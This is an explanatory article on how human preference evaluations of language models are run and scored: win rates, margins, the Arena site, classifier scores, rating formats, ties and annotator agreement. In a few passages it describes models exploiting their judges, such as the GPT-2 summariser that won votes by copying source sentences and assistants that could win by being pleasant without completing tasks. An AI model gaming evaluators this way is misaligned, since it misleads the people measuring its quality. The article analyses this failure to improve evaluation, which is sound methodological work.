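# Human preference evaluation of language model outputs: annotators, margins and automatic sentiment and toxicity scores

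## What a human preference score is and what it is compared with

Human preference evaluation means judging language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by showing people a prompt and two replies and asking which reply they prefer. Evaluators collect hundreds or thousands of these choices and report a figure such as "people preferred model A 77% of the time". Developers use these figures to decide which version of a model to release, and buyers use them to choose between products.

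Researchers often report automatic scores alongside the human preference score. A sentiment classifier scores how positive or negative a text is, and a toxicity classifier scores how likely readers are to find it rude, abusive or hateful. Both cost next to nothing per text and return the same score every time, so they would be convenient substitutes for human annotators. Whether they can replace people depends on what the human score measures, which in turn depends on how researchers collected it.

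### One comparison from start to finish

The 77% above comes from an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 model to continue passages from books in a positive tone. They trained one version on human choices and another on a sentiment classifier's scores, to find out which wrote better continuations.

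The researchers gave both models excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each model wrote 24 more tokens. A language model picks each token partly by chance, so the text that people judge is only one sample of what the model might have written. The researchers shuffled the order of the samples so that any habit of favouring the first text would affect both models equally. They sent the excerpts and continuations to Scale AI, a company that supplies paid annotators, without showing which model had written which. Three annotators judged each item, and the majority decided. (Some of the team's evaluations compared two samples from each model in the same way.) The majority preferred the version that had learned from people on 77% of the items and the other model on 23%.

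The protocol is everything the researchers fixed before the judging began: the prompts, the question, the answer options, the annotators, the number of votes per item and the counting rule. Protocols differ more than readers would guess from the headline figures. Scale's annotators had to pick a winner. NVIDIA, comparing models that answer questions about driving clips, lets annotators choose among five grades from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", with a tie in the middle, and they can also mark both outputs as bad or skip the match. A score of 77% therefore means something different under each protocol.

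### From votes to a win rate and a margin

Suppose 200 votes on models A and B come in as follows.

| Vote | Count | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 90 | 45% |
| B is better | 60 | 30% |
| Tie | 30 | 15% |
| Both are bad | 20 | 10% |

A decisive vote is a vote for one output over the other, and there are 150 of them. A tie is a vote that the two outputs are equally good. The win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins, and it depends on how votes without a winner are counted. A's win rate is 45% out of all votes, 60% out of decisive votes, and 57.5% if every vote without a winner counts as half a win for each side. All three are correct, so readers need to know which counting rule a report uses.

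The margin is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, in percentage points. In this example it is 45 − 30 = 15 points. Excluding the indecisive votes raises it to 20 points. When annotators must choose a winner, as in the GPT-2 experiment, there are no indecisive votes, and a result of 77% against 23% is a margin of 54 points.

Whether a model seems to be getting worse can depend on the counting rule. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes from the public voting site Arena, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. On average, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad". In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across the data, as the share of "both are bad" votes rose, the share of decisive votes fell and the share of ties held steady.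 Yet the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

If 20 decisive votes in the toy tally, 12 for A and 8 for B, are changed to "both are bad", A's win rate over all votes drops from 45% to 39% and its margin drops from 15 points to 13. Its win rate over decisive votes stays at 60%.

### Why comparisons displaced word-matching

Researchers used to score generated text mostly by its overlap with a reference, an answer that a person had written in advance. BLEU does this for translations and ROUGE for summaries, by counting the words and short phrases that the output and the reference share. This works well enough when good answers look alike. But a request for advice or a story has no single right answer, so an excellent reply may share very few words with the reference, while a wrong reply may differ from it only by a misplaced "not". When Ziegler and colleagues trained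 GPT-2 to summarise, their annotators preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references, so closeness to the reference could no longer measure quality. The same result is also a reason to treat annotators' preferences with care. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some annotators were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The annotators also did not prefer the model's summaries to a baseline that took an article's first three sentences.

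### What people do with the votes

Votes have two uses, and the first is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's votes between outputs to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. They then have the language model write many outputs, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the original model keeps the text coherent.

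The reward model gives each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number, $r(x,y)$. Training fits these numbers so that, for two outputs $a$ and $b$,

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}}$$

comes as close as possible to the choices people made. Only the gap between the two numbers matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a gap of about 1.2 corresponds to 77%. Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators four outputs at a time, which only puts four terms in the denominator instead of two. For the positive-tone task 5,000 choices were enough: a version trained on 20,000 beat the smaller one by just 52% to 48%. For summaries they used 60,000.

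The second use is comparing finished models. Ideally, the votes serve only as a measurement and nobody trains on them. In the GPT-2 experiments, however, Scale's annotators supplied both the training choices and the final verdicts, an arrangement the researchers themselves called "perilous". A win under those conditions shows that the model has learned to please these annotators, but not that they were rewarding the right thing. A model that has found a quirk in their judging will be rewarded for it in training and again in the final comparison.

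### Arena

Most people who have seen a preference ranking have seen Arena's. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026.

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees replies from two unnamed models. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that after the visitor votes, the site reveals the models' names and draws new models for the next reply. In the 2023–24 votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, visitors could choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". The site added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, a few days after the records begin. Visitors could also continue the conversation for several turns before voting.

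The site chooses which models to pair, and in June 2025 LMArena wrote that it showed new models and top-voted models more often than the rest. Visitors can pick the models themselves in a separate mode, but Arena excludes those votes from the rankings, along with any vote cast after the models' names appear, according to its *FAQ*. The remaining votes go into a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns wins and losses into one score for each language model.

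Arena's protocol differs from Scale's in nearly every part. Its voters are unpaid and untrained, they judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, and each battle gets one vote, where Scale's items got three. Arena's advantage is volume. *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post by the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some of the site's modes have no voting.

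Arena is also a business that sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. By that June, its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. Constantin (2026) adds in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use, so the figure is not recurring income. Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put it at $3.1 billion by October, after a $200 million funding round.

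Some companies in Arena's ranking are also its paying customers. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site also shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers to help them build better models. This creates the same risk that OpenAI's researchers faced with one contractor's annotators, of training and testing a model on the same judges, but on a public scale.

### What the classifiers take in and return

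A sentiment classifier scores one text at a time, whereas a person comparing outputs needs two texts and a question. The classifier in the GPT-2 experiment had learned from Amazon product reviews to tell positive from negative, and Ziegler and colleagues used its log-odds as the score. If the classifier gives a text probability $p$ of being positive, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A text at 50% scores 0, one at 90% scores 2.2, and one at 99% scores 4.6, with no upper limit. The score does not measure whether the text makes sense. The researchers expected that a model trained only to maximize it would end up writing incoherent text, so they kept the penalty for departing from the original model.

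To set such a score against human votes, an evaluator runs the classifier on both outputs and treats the higher-scoring one as the winner.

A toxicity classifier also scores a single text, usually with a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find the text rude, abusive or hateful. A score of 0.9 means that most readers would probably object, but it gives little information about how strongly. Researchers have long relied on the Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, which closes on 31 December 2026.

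Evaluators often convert toxicity scores to yes-or-no labels by counting every text at or above a threshold as toxic. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the classifier. Suppose four outputs from model A score 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, and four from model B score 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, A has three toxic outputs and B has one. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves A with none and B with one, so B now counts as the more toxic model even though no score has changed.

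### Agreeing about models and agreeing about outputs

When a paper reports that an automatic score "agrees with human judgement", it may mean system-level agreement, where both measures rank whole models alike, or item-level agreement, where their results match on single outputs. One can occur without the other, as an example with five prompts and a hypothetical sentiment classifier shows.

| Prompt | Annotators chose | Score of A's output | Score of B's output | Higher score |
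|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | A | 0.40 | 0.50 | B |
| 3 | A | 0.90 | 0.35 | A |
| 4 | B | 0.80 | 0.45 | A |
| 5 | B | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |

The annotators prefer A on three of the five prompts. The classifier also favors A on three, and gives it a higher average score, 0.68 against 0.48. The annotators and the classifier therefore agree perfectly at the system level. But they prefer the same output only on prompt 3, so their item-level agreement is 20%, below the 50% expected by chance.

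An automatic score that agrees with human preferences about which model is better, but not about individual replies, might be good enough for choosing which model to release. With only two models, though, even unrelated measures will put the same one first half the time, so agreement is weak evidence until it holds over many models. Such a score is not good enough for filtering replies one by one or for training, because those uses depend on the score for each reply.

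When two models are close, a classifier can agree with annotators on almost every item and still rank the models differently. Suppose annotators choose model A on 51 of 100 prompts and model B on 49. If the classifier chooses B on two of the prompts where annotators chose A and agrees with them on the rest, item-level agreement is 98%, but the classifier ranks B first, 51 to 49.

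## Setting the question: comparing, rating and allowing ties

Before collecting votes, an evaluator has to choose the prompts, what to ask about the outputs, and how many outputs to show at once. The evaluator also has to decide whether people will compare outputs or rate them, and whether to allow ties. Any of these choices can change the margin, and some can change the winner.

### Prompts and pairs

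Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so its votes reflect what those visitors wanted at the time. Research teams more often supply the prompts. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, needed questions that call for long research reports. They collected linked facts from web pages, had a language model write questions about chains of those facts, and had GPT-5 reword the questions to sound like real users. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, tested how well models describe an image before anyone draws it. They built their 400 briefs from templates, word lists and real-world design needs found on the web and rewritten. A team that supplies its own prompts can control their difficulty and coverage, but a win on those prompts applies to real users only to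 the extent that the prompts resemble what users ask.

Evaluators also choose which outputs to compare. Lv and colleagues threw out reports with evident factual errors or muddled citations and kept the best two for each question, because a model learns little from a comparison with an obvious winner. That makes sense for training data, but in an evaluation a model would no longer lose votes for the errors that the filter had removed.

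### One overall question or several

For each pair of image plans, Luo and colleagues asked separately which was more useful for the brief, which was more expressive (gave a more concrete picture), and which was more novel. Their main ranking of 14 models used a model judge, a language model that gives verdicts in place of an annotator. The table shows four models' estimated win rates against the other models.

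| Model | Usefulness | Expressiveness | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 80% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 4.7 | 61% | 80% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52% | 57% | 75% |

Gemini came first overall without a clear lead on any single question. It did so because the researchers put the three scores on a common scale and weighted them equally. If usefulness had counted double, GPT-5.4 would have come first.

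Nobody can say which weights are right, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) advises leaving the weighing to the annotators. An evaluator can still ask about coherence or accuracy, but should also ask directly which output people prefer. Lv and colleagues asked only the overall question. They told annotators to consider whether the report answers the question, how useful it is, how complete and how coherent, and set no fixed weights. When these criteria favoured different reports, annotators were to prioritise them in that order, so a fluent report on the wrong question should lose.

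The wording of an overall question can also leave things out, and results from differently worded questions would normally all be called "human preference". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators chose the system that "the user" would find more satisfying, and the criteria excluded whether the system had completed the task, so an assistant could win by being pleasant while failing to do what the user asked.

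### Two outputs or more

Ziegler and colleagues' annotators picked the best of four outputs. Each choice yields three pairwise results, because the chosen output is preferred to each of the others, but it leaves the order of those three unknown. A full ranking yields all six pairwise results. To get those six from separate comparisons, annotators would have to read every output three times.

But the pairwise results from one ranking are not independent, so an annotator who misreads one output can spoil three of them at once. For some years, the annual WMT machine translation evaluation had people rank five translations at a time and then split the rankings into pairs. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, warn that showing more than two outputs makes the task mentally harder and may reduce agreement, though they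 tested only pairs. The difficulty probably depends most on the length of the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues' continuations were 24 tokens long, so an annotator could read four quickly, whereas Lv and colleagues suggested 10 to 15 minutes for a single pair of research reports.

### Why an average rating can pick the wrong winner

Instead of comparing outputs, annotators can rate each one separately, say from 1 to 7, and the evaluator can average each model's ratings. Ratings seem to record more than votes do, because a 7 against a 2 shows a larger difference than a 5 against a 4. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the average is meaningful only if all annotators use the scale in the same way.

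| Annotator | Rating of A | Rating of B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | B |
| Average | 4.0 | 5.3 | |

Two of the three annotators prefer A, but B has the higher average. Annotator 3 may feel more strongly than the others, in which case the average should reflect that, or may just like to use both ends of the scale. The ratings look the same either way. If annotator 3 had expressed the same preference with a 4 and a 5, A would have had the higher average, 5.0 to 4.7.

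A strict annotator distorts the comparison less than one who spreads ratings more widely across the scale. If annotator 2 took three points off every rating, both models' averages would fall by one point and the gap between them would stay the same. When different people rate the two models, strictness can change the gap because it lowers the score of whichever model gets the stricter annotators.

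Evaluators often try to correct for such habits by rescaling each person's ratings to the same average and spread. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say this does not necessarily solve the problem. Extending a proof by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, they show that the problem is solved if annotators agree on the best and worst possible outputs and on the score for each. Evaluators of translations can come close to this by showing everyone a correct and an incorrect translation. This is impossible for stories, because no one can produce the best possible story as a reference.

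Ratings can mislead even with a single annotator, because whole numbers are coarse. Suppose an annotator values two outputs from model A at 3.0 each and two from model B at 2.1 and 3.1, and rounds up to the next whole number. A's true average is 3.0 and B's is 2.6. After rounding, A gets 3 and 3 while B gets 3 and 4, so B wins by 3.5 to 3.0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can reverse a preference only when the true averages are within one point of each other. The averages for two versions of the same model are usually that close.

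Annotators can compare outputs without a shared scale, but their choices don't record how strong each preference is. In the table above, A wins by two votes to one even if annotator 3 has spotted a dangerous error that the others missed. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly object that a model can win more than half its pairwise comparisons and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails catastrophically.

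In their own method, each annotator reads several outputs from two systems and then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one system is the better writer. The researchers tested it with 90 crowdworkers on stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers. Earlier research led them to expect five results: each larger model should beat the next smaller one, and human writers should beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The new method produced all five results, while averaging five-point ratings produced two.

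The ratings did better than that count suggests. They put the four models in the expected order, although two of the three gaps were too small to be statistically significant. The only result clearly against expectation was the largest model scoring above the human writers. The experiment also included no ordinary pairwise votes, so it is evidence against averaging ratings but provides little evidence about whether such votes would have done better.

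### The same texts in two formats

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators rate single replies from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared pairs of the same replies and could call them equal. For each of 500 pairs, the researchers then checked whether the ratings gave the same result as the direct comparison.

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
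|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The formats conflict on about 60% of pairs, but most of these conflicts involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other. Some would have occurred without any change of format, because people disagree with one another. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format, they gave half credit if only one of two verdicts was "equal". Agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others was 62.7%. The same scoring gives 63.1% for ratings against comparisons. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but changing the format seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator.

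The format had a more worrying effect when the researchers evaluated models. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca replies to new prompts. People then judged the picks against replies from an older OpenAI model. Ordinary Alpaca replies won 33.9% of direct comparisons, the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When people rated the replies instead, the two sets of picks improved on ordinary Alpaca by 5.0 and 4.3 points. Training on comparisons therefore had a clear advantage when people compared replies, but practically none when they rated them.

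Song and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test with professional translators. The same three people judged each translation in three formats. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked the type and severity of every error, and the researchers calculated a score from these marks. In the second, they marked errors with two translations side by side. In the third, they only chose between the two, on a five-step scale from one translation being "much better" to the other being "much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

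| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per output | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

This measure of agreement runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. On that scale, choosing between two translations without marking errors barely improved agreement over judging one translation at a time, and its main advantage was speed. Marking errors side by side helped more, probably because it made annotators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, annotators marked it the same way 68% of the time if they saw the translations together, compared with 27% if they saw them separately.

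All three formats put the better system first in nine of ten system pairs, and in the tenth the choice-only result was not statistically significant. At the 5% significance level, choices separated eight of the ten pairs and each error-marking format separated six, although Song and colleagues worry that a quick choice misses subtle differences because it produces so many ties. One weakness of the design is that the translators did the one-at-a-time work in 2023 and the rest in 2024, and they may have changed in between.

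In Song and colleagues' data, comparing translations produced more ties than judging them separately. In Bansal and colleagues' data, comparing replies produced fewer ties than rating them separately, 31% against 41%. The likely reason is that the two experiments used different scales. Two replies rated out of 7 will often get the same score, while translation scores built from weighted errors are seldom exactly equal.

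Newer evidence is more limited. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a test of both formats on the same 612 pairs, but these were pairs of images, not text. One measure of how similarly annotators ranked the images was 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings, while a second was almost the same for both, at 0.55 and 0.53.

For text, *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) used both formats, but on different sets of stories, so its results cannot show which is better. They do show that ratings can work for comparing two conditions. Three people rated 50 pairs of stories. The same model wrote both stories in a pair, one after receiving all its instructions at once and the other after receiving them bit by bit. The raters agreed poorly, at 0.04 to 0.23 depending on the quality being rated. Even so,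 the stories written from full instructions scored 0.53 points higher for structure on a five-point scale, and came out ahead in 35 of the 50 pairs. All three people rated both stories in every pair, so one person's strictness could not favour either condition.

Comparison is the better default for ranking two models because it is quick and does not depend on a shared scale. An evaluator who needs ratings should at least have the same people rate both models' outputs.

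### Forced choice or ties

Lv and colleagues made their annotators pick a winner every time, because in pilot studies the borderline pairs became the noisiest part of the data when annotators could call ties. They preferred to collect at least three forced votes on each pair and use the majority choice. They planned to drop any pair that still had no majority after a fourth vote. Since three two-way votes cannot tie, that rule will rarely apply, and a label may rest on a two-to-one split. Anyone using forced votes should publish the splits as well as the winners.

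Forcing a choice does not distort the margin if people divide evenly on pairs they cannot tell apart, because those votes cancel out. But people may settle such pairs by habit, for example by choosing the longer text, and the margin then partly reflects that habit.

Weak preferences are unreliable. In a repeat test described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 they had first rated "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested models only on the "much better" choices. This gives cleaner data but removes the close calls that matter most when two models are nearly equal.

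In the dialogue experiment in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, annotators could answer "about the same". Two annotators gave the same verdict 47.4% of the time with ties included and 65.1% of the time with ties excluded. Part of that rise is automatic, because two people agree by chance more often when there are only two possible answers. Agreement corrected for chance also rose, from 0.19 to 0.30. This does not show that banning ties would have raised agreement, because the calculation left out the pairs that people found hard, and a forced choice would have made them guess on those pairs.

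Luo and colleagues restricted ties for the human annotators who checked their model judge. Annotators could call a tie only if there was no "stable, explainable winner", meaning that both outputs were similarly strong or similarly weak, or that their advantages cancelled out. They could not call a tie just because they were unsure. They had a separate flag for faulty items, such as a reply that had been cut off, so that they would not use "tie" to report them. A majority of annotators chose a tie on 115 of 720 items (16%).

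Whether to allow ties depends on what the result is for. Forced votes are adequate for finding out which of two models is ahead. Finding out whether users would notice the difference requires ties, because a forced vote is recorded the same way whether the winner was obvious or the annotator guessed. How to count ties in the win rate is a separate decision.

### "Both are bad" and rising standards

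Arena's "both are bad" button gives neither model a win, just as a tie does. But a "both are bad" vote is closer to a rating, because the voter judges the two answers against what they consider acceptable rather than against each other.

Chen and colleagues put this in a simple model. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and $r$ the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers when

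$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r.$$

If two voters both rate answer A at 6 and answer B at 5, the one with a threshold of 5 picks A, while the one with a threshold of 7 rejects both but still thinks A is better. A rising threshold can therefore make models look worse without changing which model people prefer.

Their November 2026 study tested whether this had happened between May 2023 and August 2024, using 1,260,967 Arena votes on unchanged models. Some of these models were dated releases that the vendor promises not to change, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314, and others had weights that anyone can download. The researchers compared each pair of models only with itself over time, so the arrival of newer models could not produce a trend.

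For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and by 1.91 points a month in 2024. By August 2024 it was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. Across the whole site the share rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, because the models on offer had improved greatly in the meantime, which roughly offset the voters' increasing harshness.

The voters' choice between the two models was much steadier. When they picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and the monthly trend in that share was 0.00 points. Allowing for sampling error, the share could have moved by at most 1.9 points in either direction over those seven and a half months, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, falling by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when few people were voting,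 before levelling off. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore comes mainly from 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes.

The first of three other explanations to rule out was that people had started asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels for its difficulty, and the rise was still 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts without follow-up questions, it was 1.30. However, the public records contain no prompt text, and the measured features explain only a small part of how people voted, so the prompts may have changed in some way that none of the labels captured.

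The models might also have changed under the same names, for instance if the company running them altered a hidden instruction or cut the maximum length. The rise appeared among dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases (1.41 points a month) and among downloadable models (2.12 points). It also appeared among models whose answers had kept a stable length (1.16 points), which makes such a change less likely.

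The researchers found 56 changes to the code of the website's voting page, eleven of them large. They measured the trend only within the periods between changes, so that a jump after a redesign would not count towards it. The rise was 2.61 points a month when they divided the data at the large changes only, and 1.03 when they divided it at all 56. The upward direction therefore looks secure, but the exact rate is less certain.

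The remaining possibility was that the voters had changed. Arena's records track voters by an identifier based on their network address, which may cover more than one person. Among identifiers seen for at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, so the trend did not come merely from tougher people joining. Newcomers were also harsher than earlier newcomers, starting with their first recorded vote. The data cannot show whether voters had raised their threshold or become better at spotting flaws. They also end on 14 August 2024, so they cannot show whether voters have kept getting stricter since then.

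A developer may mistake this drift for a fault in its model. Of 18 models with many votes, 17 drew significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, although none of them had changed. When the researchers estimated each month's drift from other pairs and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An evaluator can make the same correction by keeping a few unchanged models in every round. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking two questions about each pair, a forced choice between the answers and a separate judgement of whether each is acceptable, to separate changes in standards from changes in preference.

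## Choosing annotators and checking their agreement

Two groups of annotators can read the same outputs and pick different winners, and people within a group often disagree too. Before trusting a margin, a reader should know who the annotators were and how often they agreed.

### Who can judge

Crowdworkers take short paid tasks through websites such as Prolific. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 of them £9 an hour to talk to language models and rate the replies. The work took 70 minutes on average, which left little time for training, but the researchers deliberately gave no rules for what makes a good reply because they wanted people's own opinions.

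Trained contractors stay on a project for longer and can learn detailed instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 of them to help train and test InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Experts can catch errors that others would miss, but they are slow and expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional work, and each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average.

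A product's users know what they meant by their own prompts, but contractors have to guess. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to skip any prompt whose purpose was very unclear. However, a user who asks a medical question, for example, usually cannot check the answer.

The choice of annotators can change how models rank. Kirk and colleagues applied one ranking method to ratings from their PRISM participants and to votes from Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in the PRISM data than in the Arena data, and zephyr-7b, a small model that anyone can download, did significantly better. But the datasets differed in more than their annotators. PRISM participants talked more about values and controversies than Arena visitors did, and the models in PRISM had instructions to keep their replies to 50 words.

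### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same verdict. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of outputs from models A and B.

| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First annotator chose B | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 pairs, so raw agreement is 75%. But both of them choose A most of the time, and they would often agree even if neither read the outputs. Two people who picked A at random 75% and 70% of the time would agree on this share of pairs:

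$$p_e = 0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.60$$

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If two annotators agree on 75% of items and each splits their votes evenly between two models, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.5. Chance agreement depends on how the votes split and how many options the annotators have, so raw agreement figures are hard to compare between evaluations that differ in either.

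Kappa suits two annotators who have judged all the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more annotators and with gaps in the data. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed within items, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the items. In the table above these are 0.25 and 0.40, which gives an alpha of 0.38, almost the same as kappa. With graded answers, alpha can count a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5, as can weighted kappa.

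None of these figures shows that the annotators are right. Two people who always choose the longer text will agree perfectly.

### Summaries that won by copying

The summarisation experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows how a lopsided result can mislead. They tuned GPT-2 on human choices between summaries, separately for Reddit posts and news articles. The Reddit posts came with short summaries by their posters, and the news articles with the publisher's highlights. To compare two systems, the researchers collected summaries of 1,024 texts from each and again took the majority of three votes.

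| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model against human-written summaries | 96–4 | 84–16 |
| Tuned model against the first three sentences | 45–55 | 40–60 |
| First three sentences against human-written summaries | 97–3 | 89–11 |
| Tuned model against a model trained on human-written summaries | 97–3 | 80–20 |
| Tuned model against a model trained both ways | 80–20 | 74–26 |

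The tuned model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, and a program that just copied the first three sentences beat it. The first row alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the model writes far better summaries than people do.

ROUGE, the word-overlap score, gave a different order. These are averages of three versions of the score.

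| System | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 11.8 | 31.6 |
| Tuned on human choices | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 11.9 | 31.1 |
| Trained both ways | 12.5 | 31.6 |

On Reddit posts, ROUGE ranks the model trained both ways first and the one tuned only on human choices last, but annotators preferred the model tuned only on choices by 80 to 20. ROUGE gives higher scores to models that have learned to imitate the reference summaries, so its ranking does not show which model was better.

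Accuracy gave the annotators one good reason to like copied text. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each system on each dataset by hand. The tuned model's summaries were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 11 and 20 for the model trained both ways, which often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. The researchers had instructed annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had not asked them to penalise copying.

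Ziegler and colleagues thought this could not explain why human-written summaries lost so badly, so they suspected some annotators of using copied text as a shortcut. Quality control was harder because the model was being retrained on votes as they came in, and the researchers did not catch the habit in time.

Their agreement figures fit that suspicion. Annotators chose the best of four outputs, so chance agreement was 25%. The authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The paper's main text says they agreed with the annotators 38% of the time on the positive-tone task and 46% on Reddit summaries, but a table in its appendix lists those two numbers as agreement between pairs of annotators.

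| Who is compared (appendix figures) | Positive tone | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| An author and an annotator | 44% | 38% |

Either way, the annotators were judging something other than what the authors intended, or judging it carelessly. If the appendix is right, the Reddit figures support the first explanation. Careless annotators should agree with one another even less than with a careful author, and the annotators did so on the positive-tone task. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another more than with the authors, as people would if they shared a shortcut. The evidence is thin because the author–annotator agreement figure could easily be off by 5 points.

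The contractor, Scale AI, tested its workers by mixing in items on which several trusted annotators had already agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This test catches people who click at random but would miss a shortcut that the trusted annotators also used, although Scale sometimes also checked against a few answers from the authors.

### Closer supervision

A year later, much of the same team tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They stopped retraining the model continuously and sent annotators large batches of comparisons, which left time to check the work. They paid annotators by the hour, so rushing earned nothing extra.

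New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons they got immediate feedback showing which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and only those who reached a minimum speed and level of agreement stayed. Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote what they thought each one meant without seeing the original post, which exposed summaries that made sense only to someone who had read it. Between 10% and 20% of the questions given to each annotator came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare annotators. The researchers also answered annotators' questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers.

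Annotators' standards could still have drifted over the months, so most batches included comparisons between the same older model's summaries and the human-written ones. The share of votes for each stayed roughly constant.

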